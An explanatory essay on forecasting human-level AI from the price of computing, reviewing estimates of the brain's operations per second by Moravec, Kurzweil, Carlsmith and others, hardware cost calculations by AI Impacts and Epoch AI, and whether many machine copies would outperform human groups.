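# The price of human-equivalent computing, and whether many human-level machines would outperform humanity

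## What does it mean to buy one human-equivalent machine for a given price?

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to date the arrival of humanlike machines from the price of computing. They estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs, find out how much computing speed a dollar buys, and work out the year in which a computer as fast as a brain will cost no more than some familiar sum, such as the price of a personal computer or an hour of someone's wages. They often add that once one such machine is cheap, a company or a government can buy a million of them, and that a million machines that each work as well as a person would outdo any group of people.

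The claim conflates hardware as powerful as a brain, a system that works as well as a person, and a population of systems that achieves more than people do. A laboratory could own the hardware but lack the software, or run a million capable systems that mostly interfere with one another.

### Chips, models and copies

Engineers rate a computer chip by the number of operations it completes per second. For AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have decimal places. FLOP counts operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The price-performance of hardware is its speed divided by its price.

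Older forecasts use other units. The roboticist Hans Moravec counted millions of instructions per second (MIPS) in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), while the inventor Ray Kurzweil counted "calculations per second" in his essay *The law of accelerating returns* (2001). The units do not convert exactly. A programmer points out in the blog review *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024) that, on an old mainframe, moving a number might take one tick of the machine's clock and adding two numbers might take six. Such differences are small compared with the disagreement about the brain itself. Moravec put it at 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) operations per second, and Kurzweil's 2001 estimate was two hundred times as large.

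Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its output. Running the finished model is called inference. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units a little shorter than a word on average, and each token takes some computation.

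Because the weights are just a file, an operator can load them onto many machines at once. Each running instance is a copy, with the same weights as the others but possibly different information to work with. In 1998, Moravec expected big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, to do the training. The makers would then copy the results into great numbers of robots with modest processors. Training is paid for once. Each additional copy costs only the hardware and electricity to run it, which is the cost that matters to someone who wants a million.

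### A brain's worth of hardware and a person's worth of work

Brain-equivalent hardware performs as many operations per second as a human brain does by some estimate, whatever software it runs. A human-equivalent worker is an AI system, together with its hardware, that does as much work on a stated set of tasks as one person would in the same time. The definition has to include the tasks because a system may match an accountant at accounting but be unable to do a receptionist's job.

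IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, shows that a machine can outperform the best human at a task without brain-equivalent hardware. It examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Moravec credited Deep Blue with about 3 million MIPS while it played chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Its general-purpose part ran at only a thousand MIPS, and it could do almost nothing besides play chess. A computer could also match the brain's speed without matching human abilities, for example if it only ran payroll software.

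Neither forecaster thought hardware alone would be enough. Kurzweil called it "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level capability and said software was even more important. Deep Blue suggests that hardware equivalent to a brain isn't necessary either, if the task is narrow enough. Moravec expected cheap machines to have the hardware in the 2020s, but in his article *Rise of the Robots*, published a year after the hardware forecast, he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with a person's intellectual capabilities. Quoting only the hardware date makes his forecast seem more than a decade earlier than it was.

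### Where the $1,000 comes from

The price point is the price at which someone compares a machine with a person, and the most familiar one is $1,000. Moravec used it as early as 1988 in his book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would be by 2030. His 1998 paper gave an economic reason to focus on the cheaper machine. The fastest supercomputers of the day cost tens of millions of dollars and performed a few million MIPS. He thought that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough to match a brain, but that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one "ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real ones were available and physicists needed the machine for simulations that nothing else could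 do. Humanlike machines, he wrote, would "make economic sense only when they cost less than humans", for example when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

The $1,000 figure was convenient as well as persuasive, because Moravec's chart of progress since 1900 already showed how many MIPS that amount would buy. In 1990 it bought a low-end personal computer with 1 MIPS. At that price, the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain would have cost $100 billion. He projected that home computers would have that much power before 2030.

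Moravec had another reason to care about cheap machines, one that concerned researchers more than employers. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a web page for his book of that year, traces the computers that AI laboratories could afford, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. Budgets fell about as fast as price-performance rose, so for three decades a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS to work with. If laboratories could only ever afford small machines, no one could try to write human-level software until a brain's worth of computing became cheap enough for them to buy.

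As a test of whether a machine costs less than a person, though, $1,000 is oddly strict. A purchase price and a wage are different kinds of quantity, and to compare them one has to spread the purchase over the hours the machine works:

hourly cost = purchase price ÷ hours of service + electricity and upkeep per hour

Suppose a machine runs day and night for three years, about 26,000 hours. Before electricity and upkeep, a $1,000 machine then costs about 4 cents an hour, and a $500,000 machine costs about $19 an hour, still below a $20 wage. If there is only enough work to fill a person's 2,000 hours a year, the break-even purchase price drops to about $120,000, still 120 times Moravec's figure. Running around the clock, even his $20 million supercomputer costs roughly $760 an hour, which is high but plausible for a rare specialist. These figures are only illustrative and assume software that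 nobody had. They show that a machine can become cheaper than a worker many years before its price falls to $1,000, so forecasters need to specify which threshold they mean.

The price of a machine is even harder to define when the hardware can only be rented. According to the blog review of Kurzweil's latest book, the last two machines on his central price chart are Google's Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that customers can lease but not buy. Placing them on the chart required converting a rental charge into a purchase price.

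### From one brain to all of them

Kurzweil turned the single price point into a sequence. His 2001 essay multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. For what he calls the "Human Race" he multiplies again by ten billion people. Extrapolating the price of computing gave him these dates:

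| Year | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| around 2023 | $1,000 | one human brain's worth of computing |
| around 2037 | one cent | one human brain's worth |
| around 2049 | $1,000 | the worth of all human brains |
| around 2059 | one cent | the worth of all human brains |

Elsewhere in the essay he rounds the dates and adds a step. He predicts that personal computers will match one brain by around 2020, and that $1,000 of computing will match a village of about a thousand brains by 2030 and every human brain on Earth by 2050. He kept those dates in 2005, when he was using a lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶.

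The wait between "one brain for $1,000" and "all brains for $1,000" does not depend on how fast a brain is, because the price has to fall by a factor of ten billion in any case. That takes about 33 doublings of price-performance. For these to fit between 2023 and 2049, computing per dollar must double about every nine months. Kurzweil thought it would, because he believed that the rate of improvement was itself rising. But in his 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. At that pace, the 33 doublings take 44 years instead of 26.

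The 2024 book keeps his best-known dates. He expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, conversing in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, by 2029. He puts the "Singularity", his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, at around 2045. His estimate of the brain's computing speed seems to have changed more. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, one reader's account on a personal blog, the new book lowers it to 10¹⁴ calculations per second. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, says a dollar buys half a trillion calculations per second. The number of brains a thousand dollars buys therefore depends heavily on the estimate used, with five at the lower figure and a fortieth of one at the 2001 figure.

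Every entry in the sequence describes only processing power, so the 2049 entry does not mean that $1,000 of hardware will do what humanity does.

### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the reasoning from a cheap machine to a superhuman population has six steps:

1. A human brain performs the equivalent of F operations per second.
2. Hardware costs p dollars for each operation per second.
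3. One brain-equivalent machine therefore costs F × p dollars.
4. A budget of B dollars buys N = B / (F × p) machines.
5. Software exists that makes each machine as able as a person.
6. Together, the N machines achieve more than human groups do.

In Kurzweil's milestone for 2023, for example, F is 2 × 10¹⁶ and F × p is $1,000, so a budget of $1 billion buys a million machines. If matching the brain takes a hundred times as much computing, the same money buys ten thousand.

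Steps 1 and 2 are measurements. Anyone can look up the price of a chip, but every value of F is less certain because it depends on a theory about which events in a brain count as operations. Steps 3 and 4 are economics. For a handful of machines they are plain arithmetic, but the division in step 4 assumes that p stays fixed however large the order. A buyer who wants a hundred million machines competes for a limited supply of chips and electricity and drives up the price. The same formula applies to machines that work by the hour, with hourly costs in place of purchase prices.

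AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2005 book's case and shows these first four steps at their most ambitious. The reconstruction, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, starts from a forecast that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and an estimate that the world was already spending more than $100 billion a year on computing when Kurzweil wrote. He expected that spending to reach $1 trillion by 2030. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so a single year's purchases would supply 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil placed the Singularity later, in the mid-2040s, when he expected a year's purchases to exceed human capacity about a billionfold. A margin that large might make up for a great deal of waste, but the calculation includes no estimate of that waste.

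Step 5 is a claim about engineering. Chip prices and neuron counts have almost no bearing on it, except that cheap computing makes it easier to search for the software.

Step 6 is a claim about groups, and proving all the earlier steps would not settle it. A thousand people may accomplish less than a thousand times what one person does, because they spend effort on dividing the work, keeping one another informed and combining the results. This effort may grow as the group does. Kurzweil's essay gives one reason for optimism about machines, which is that a computer that learns a skill can immediately pass it to billions of others. That would remove most of the cost of educating a workforce, but it doesn't show how well the machines would cooperate on a single job.

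### Superhuman compared with whom?

"More than human groups" needs a comparison group, and people who disagree about step 6 often have different ones in mind.

The easiest test for a group of machines is to outperform an equal number of people given the same task and the same time. A thousand machines might pass it merely because they work at night and do not quit. A harder test is to outperform the largest human organisations. The biggest employers and armies have around two million members, along with procedures, specialists and equipment built up over decades. The hardest is to outperform humanity as a whole, about eight billion people with all their institutions and accumulated knowledge. A thousand machines that beat a thousand programmers would still fall far short of a large software company, and a population of machines that outperformed every company might add only modestly to what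 the world's scientists discover. Kurzweil's village and his "Human Race" are near the two ends of this range, but he compares machines with them by calculations per second, not by results.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction, between three ways of being superhuman, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in an online reference work, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Companies and scientific communities are also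 systems of many intellects, so a collective superintelligence would presumably have to outperform them by a wide margin too, and outworking an equal number of people would not be enough.

The price argument is mainly about collective superintelligence, since the budget in step 4 buys a number of machines. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks its members can split up and complete in parallel, and that it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. The formula for N includes only the effect of adding members.

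Money can also buy some speed. An operator with hardware for a thousand copies might instead run one copy faster, until its work can no longer be divided among more chips. Speed matters for work such as a long proof or a delicate negotiation, where each step depends on the one before. A mind a thousand times as fast as a person finishes three years of such work in about a day, while a thousand minds at human speed may still need most of the three years. The formula has no term for quality. More copies of a model that cannot grasp a problem will not grasp it either, though a larger budget could pay for training a better model.

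## How much computing does a human brain do?

Published estimates of the brain's computing speed range from about 10¹² to more than 10²⁵ operations per second. This speed is F in the price argument, so an estimate of F that is a thousand times too low makes the estimated price a thousand times too low.

The estimates differ so much because nobody knows which events in a brain to count. A human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which most forecasters round up to 100 billion. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the cell's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Each neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. A forecaster who counts every change in voltage or chemistry inside the cell might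 get a number of operations billions of times higher than one who counts only each spike that reaches a synapse.

### Matching the work or copying the brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most detailed review discussed here. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts for it. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, such as writing a competent review of a scientific paper within a week, assuming someone had already written the software.

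Showing that some amount of computing is enough to match the brain doesn't show that this much is necessary. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge available to study is steel. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks can do the job of the steel, but that doesn't mean 90,000 would be too few. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to unless the engineer specifies what the bricks have to do.

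Emulation is a more demanding target. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces the brain's internal workings closely enough to produce the same behaviour. Simulating an accountant's neurons while she adds up a column of figures takes vastly more operations than the few a computer needs to get the same total directly. Much of the spread between 10¹⁴ and 10²⁵ comes from forecasters choosing different targets, so two very different estimates may both be right.

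### Scaling up from the eye

The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does a job that robot-vision programmers had partly learned to imitate by the 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used it to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. About a million fibres leave the retina, each reporting whether there is an edge or some movement in its own patch of the image. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second:

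1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The forecasting researcher Katja Grace (2015) converted this into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a relationship between the two units that others had observed in real computers.

Moravec's total works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His total is instead an estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's work using efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

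Both halves of the calculation are open to question. The retina does more than detect edges and movement; for example, it anticipates motion and signals when an expected flash of light fails to arrive. The scaling factor depends on what one compares. Carlsmith found that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain.

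Later models of the retina imply much higher figures. Batty and colleagues (2017) and Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Carlsmith estimates that modelling a whole retina this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and that a whole brain would take 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. He treats this as weak evidence, because he is unsure how the networks would scale to a million cells and suspects they are larger than they need to be. Image-recognition networks handle bigger pictures with a similar amount of computing, and they presumably have to detect edges too. Predicting every spike is also closer to emulation than what Moravec had in mind.

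The same approach works, loosely, for the parts of the brain that interpret images. The program EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, using about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the visual cortex did nothing but sort photographs, scaling up by neuron count would give just 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain. But the visual cortex also helps to predict what will happen next and to control movement, and people recognise far more than 1,000 kinds of object. Correcting for this would raise the estimate, but by how much is largely guesswork.

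Kurzweil's best-known figure, the 10¹⁶ calculations per second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), also comes from scaling up estimates for parts of the brain. Work on how the auditory system locates sounds gave 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁵. He chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

### Counting synapses and spikes

In the same book Kurzweil made a much higher estimate, for a simulation detailed enough to preserve a particular person's personality. He took the 10¹⁴ connections from his 2001 essay, each acting 200 times a second, and allowed about 1,000 calculations for each event. That gave him an upper limit of about 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

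The weak point in Kurzweil's estimate is the assumption that each connection carries 200 spikes a second. A neuron can fire more than 100 times in a second but rarely does, because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie (2003) calculated from the energy supply that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. If each connection carries one spike a second instead of 200, Kurzweil's count falls to 10¹⁴ events per second, and his upper limit falls to about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.

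Carlsmith puts most weight on a calculation of this kind, which he calls the mechanistic method, with the lower spike rates:

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³

high end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

The low end is one FLOP per spike, because in the simplest model a spike just adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. A more detailed model of a synapse needs about 40 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 to cover that and things he might have missed.

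A simulation must also work out whether each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the simulation may have to recalculate each neuron's state a thousand or more times a second, whether or not anything has happened. A very simple model neuron takes about 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents in a nerve cell, takes about a million. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

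Learning requires additional computation because the strengths of synapses change with experience. Carlsmith found that several models of learning require only a few more operations per spike. The usual method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. He expected the brain's other signals, such as slow-spreading chemicals and the activity of non-neuronal cells, to add little, because many are slower or less precise than spikes and the non-neuronal cells use far less energy than neurons. He says this expectation rests as much on his judgement of what neuroscientists emphasise as on findings.

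Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. On a logarithmic scale, 10¹⁵ is the middle of his range. He thought the arguments for a lower figure were stronger than those for a higher one. For instance, groups of thousands of neurons often vary together in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be able to simulate the group without simulating each neuron.

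He also applied the mechanistic method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per tick, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 1/200,000 of that estimate. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful work in the same way, although nobody knows by how much.

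The 10¹⁵ figure is therefore an informed guess. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower numbers. Similar estimates in the literature add little support, because most use the same multiplication and would share the same error if spikes at synapses were the wrong thing to count.

### Emulating a whole brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked a different question in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They estimated how much computing a copy of the brain would need at different levels of detail. Grace lists the three levels that participants at their workshop found most plausible:

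- A spiking neural network, which tracks when each neuron fires, takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- A model of the cells' electrophysiology, meaning the voltages and currents within them, takes 10²².
- A model of the metabolome, the chemicals involved in the cells' metabolism, takes 10²⁵.

The roadmap's full range is even wider, from 10¹⁵ for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The workshop's preference came from an informal poll of people attending a meeting on brain emulation, who are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

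Much of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s comes from how people count. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives one spike a second. A program that does one FLOP only when a spike arrives needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A program that simulates the same network but updates every synapse every millisecond needs 10¹⁸, and 99.9% of its updates are to synapses that have received no spike in that millisecond. The levels above 10¹⁸, by contrast, add new physical detail.

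People who have built large simulations give figures near the roadmap's lowest plausible level. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009), a team that included IBM researchers, estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but one of them, Dharmendra Modha, told the press that year that it would take 4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Henry Markram, who led efforts to simulate brain tissue in great detail, also estimated 10¹⁸ for a very detailed simulation, and in a 2018 talk he estimated about 4 × 10²⁹ for a molecular one. Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist who simulated a brain-scale network, estimated that running one in real time would take about a million 384-gigahertz processors, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles per second in total.

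These figures describe the computing needed to run equations that may be the wrong ones. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle seemed to be that researchers didn't know enough about what the cells do, rather than a lack of computing power.

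### One neuron as a deep network

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from work on single cells. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) took a detailed computer model of one type of neuron from the cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. That is two million times his preferred figure and twice 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he gave less than a 10% chance of being too low.

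The difficulty came from NMDA receptors on the neuron's dendrites, the branching fibres that collect its inputs. When the team removed the receptors' electrical effects from the model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

There are several reasons to doubt the figure of 2 × 10²¹. The team said that a smaller network could probably do the job. The network had to reproduce the cell's exact voltage as well as its spikes, and the brain may not depend on such precision. It also predicted a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how faithful that model is. Most importantly, a machine that can predict a system may be far more capable than the system. For example, meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. The team proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn,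 such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single cell could do that, it would be strong evidence against simple models of neurons.

Other results suggest that dendrites add less. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) predicted 94% of the variation in another detailed model neuron with a network of only two layers, and 82% with a single layer.

Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's project, made a more general argument from the shape of dendrites. Because dendrites branch like a tree, each input feeds into one branch, and the number of extra calculations can't exceed the number of inputs. In Carlsmith's toy example, adding up 1,000 inputs and deciding whether to fire takes 1,010 FLOP. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own calculation, raises this to 1,120. Even with the maximum number of branches, the total rises only about elevenfold.

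But the argument works only for a program that already updates every input at every moment. A program that waits for spikes needs much less computing to handle its inputs, so recalculating hundreds of dendritic branches every millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred or more. This is why Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computing firing decisions require.

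### What 20 watts allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computing that power can support. Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Dividing 20 watts by this minimum gives the largest number of irreversible operations the brain could perform each second. Sandberg (2016) got 1.6 × 10²² using 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At body temperature, however, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the limit should be closer to 7 × 10²¹.

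This limit applies to single-bit operations, and a FLOP on a digital chip consists of many simpler steps. The number of FLOP/s needed to match the brain should therefore be lower still, unless the brain works in a way that is unusually hard to imitate on a chip. Carlsmith doubts that the requirement exceeds the limit but does not consider the argument conclusive.

The limit also implies that a metabolome-level emulation, among the highest estimates at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, would perform more than a thousand times as many operations as the brain has the energy to carry out irreversibly. Most of that arithmetic would simulate the brain's chemistry without adding anything to its thinking.

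Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires per bit. If that ratio applied to the brain's whole 20 watts, the brain would handle very roughly 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. Bits and FLOP measure different things, so the match with Carlsmith's range may be partly luck, but this calculation starts from energy and doesn't need a count of synapses. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for the equivalent of one operation.

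### Is speed the right thing to measure?

A computer also has to store information and move it to its processors. A machine with plenty of FLOP/s but too little memory will sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are always sufficient, so he warns against using his numbers to decide which actual computers could match a brain.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, allowing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. With 10¹⁵ synapses it would be 1,000 terabytes. One byte may be somewhat generous. Bartol and colleagues (2015) found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, a little over half a byte, and some other estimates are lower. In practice a simulation can need far more memory. Izhikevich's would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's wiring at every step,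 which saved memory but required more computing.

Moving the data may be harder than storing it. Based on Carlsmith's spike counts, a program that fetches one byte each time a spike reaches a synapse would have to move 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second. A program that reads every synapse every millisecond would have to move at least 100,000 terabytes per second. The brain largely avoids this problem because it stores information where it computes, while a conventional computer moves data back and forth between memory and processor.

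AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures communication instead. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, comes from a test in which a supercomputer traces its way through a huge random network, and the score is the number of links it follows each second. Synapses are links between neurons, so the brain's score is the number of synapses times the average spike rate:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

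The best computer on the test in 2014, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10¹³, just inside the bottom of this range. The comparison is loose, because a neuron has thousands of connections while a point in the test network has about 32 on average. A spike may also carry more information than a single step along a link. But spikes are easier to count than operations, since no one has to decide how much calculation each spike represents.

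Converting TEPS into FLOP/s requires making that decision again. AI Impacts compared a small set of computers and found about 1.7 billion TEPS for each trillion FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, its TEPS score corresponds to what Carlsmith gives as roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This figure starts from nearly the same count of spikes as his own estimate, so it gives little independent support for a higher one. The ratio amounts to about 600 FLOP per spike, whereas he allowed between 1 and 100. It comes from supercomputers, which are often much better at arithmetic than at moving data, and there is little reason to think that evolution produced the same balance. The TEPS figure is more useful unconverted, as a separate requirement that a machine may fail to meet even if it has enough FLOP/s.

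### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main values of F from lowest to highest. The task-performance rows apply to a machine that only has to do a person's work. The emulation rows matter if developers have to copy a brain because they can't find the software any other way.

| FLOP/s | Basis | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end: few synapses, rare spikes, one FLOP per spike | task performance |
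| 3 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | Moravec, scaled up from the retina; the lower figure is Grace's conversion | task performance |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | task performance |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil (2005), scaled up from simulations of brain regions, then raised to be cautious | imitating the brain's functions |
| 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | AI Impacts, converted from TEPS | matching the brain's communication |
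| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end: 100 FLOP per spike | task performance |
| 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neural network | emulation |
| 2 × 10²¹ | Beniaguev and colleagues' network, multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons | reproducing each neuron's output |
| 10²² | Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | emulation |
| 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | emulation |

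## What does brain-equivalent hardware cost, and how fast is the price falling?

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) priced brain-equivalent hardware at about $3 for each billion FLOP/s, using estimates of the brain's computing power from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. At that price, the hardware would cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion, or between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour over five years of continuous use. Nearly all of that range comes from disagreement about the brain's computing power. At Carlsmith's later middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the hardware would cost $3 million at the 2015 price.

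Matching the brain's communication was more expensive. AI Impacts estimated that hardware with the brain's TEPS score cost $200 million to $7 billion, or $4,700 to $170,000 an hour with electricity. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* explains the method and relies mainly on the supercomputer Sequoia, which its owner bought for about $250million. Over five years that is about $5,700 an hour, plus $400 an hour for electricity, and dividing by Sequoia's score gives 26 cents an hour for each billion TEPS. The evidence is thin because AI Impacts found prices for only five supercomputers and doubted that those prices were reliable, although an iPad 3 had the same price per TEPS.

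Storage was comparatively cheap, at $300 to $3,000 for the 10 to 100 terabytes that AI Impacts assumed a brain needs. The prices for storage, TEPS and FLOP/s should not be added together, because a machine bought for its TEPS also provides FLOP/s. The most expensive requirement largely determines the total cost. Part of the gap between the TEPS and FLOP/s prices comes from the choice of machine. AI Impacts' ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s implies that a supercomputer cost about $19 per billion FLOP/s, six times the price used in the FLOP/s calculation.

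### A formula for the date

Two years later AI Impacts turned prices like these into a forecast. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) asks when a machine with the brain's computing speed will cost no more per hour than a person:

T = log(H/C) ÷ log(R)

T is the number of years to wait. H is the price-performance at which hardware competes with a person, C is the current price-performance, and R is the factor by which price-performance grows each year.

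To find H, AI Impacts assumed that a person earns $100 an hour and that hardware lasts three years. A machine running day and night for three years at $100 an hour costs $2.6 million, which is 2,600 times Moravec's threshold of $1,000. Dividing the brain estimates converted from TEPS, 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by $2.6 million gives an H between 4 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s per dollar. AI Impacts took C to be 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰ and R to be 1.16 to 1.78. That range for R runs from a tenfold improvement every sixteen years to one every four years.

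With the least favourable values, hardware had to improve 433-fold at 16% a year, which takes 41 years. With the most favourable values of H and C, hardware already exceeded the requirement, and the formula gives −14 years, which puts the threshold at about 2003. The growth rate matters as much as the starting point. At 78% a year, the 433-fold improvement takes about ten years instead of 41.

AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with probability distributions instead of end points. The estimated wait ran from −14 to 22 years with the same brain estimates, and from −31 to 99 years with a much wider set. Giving the narrower set 60% of the weight, AI Impacts estimated a 30% chance that the threshold had already been passed, a 45% chance that it would be passed between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would be passed later. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

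### How quickly chips have improved

In 2022, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured growth from a larger set of prices, covering 470 models of graphics processing unit (GPU) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs began as chips for video games and do many calculations at once, which makes them suitable for AI. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. That is a little slower than Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. It is much slower than "Huang's law", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPU performance rises 25-fold every five years.

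More recent data suggest faster growth. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 through 2025, giving more weight to the chips buyers spent the most on. A dollar bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

Performance per dollar improved by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because most spending went to one chip, Nvidia's H100, whose price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, offered roughly 1.8 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips made up almost 80% of spending, and performance per dollar was roughly doubling every year.

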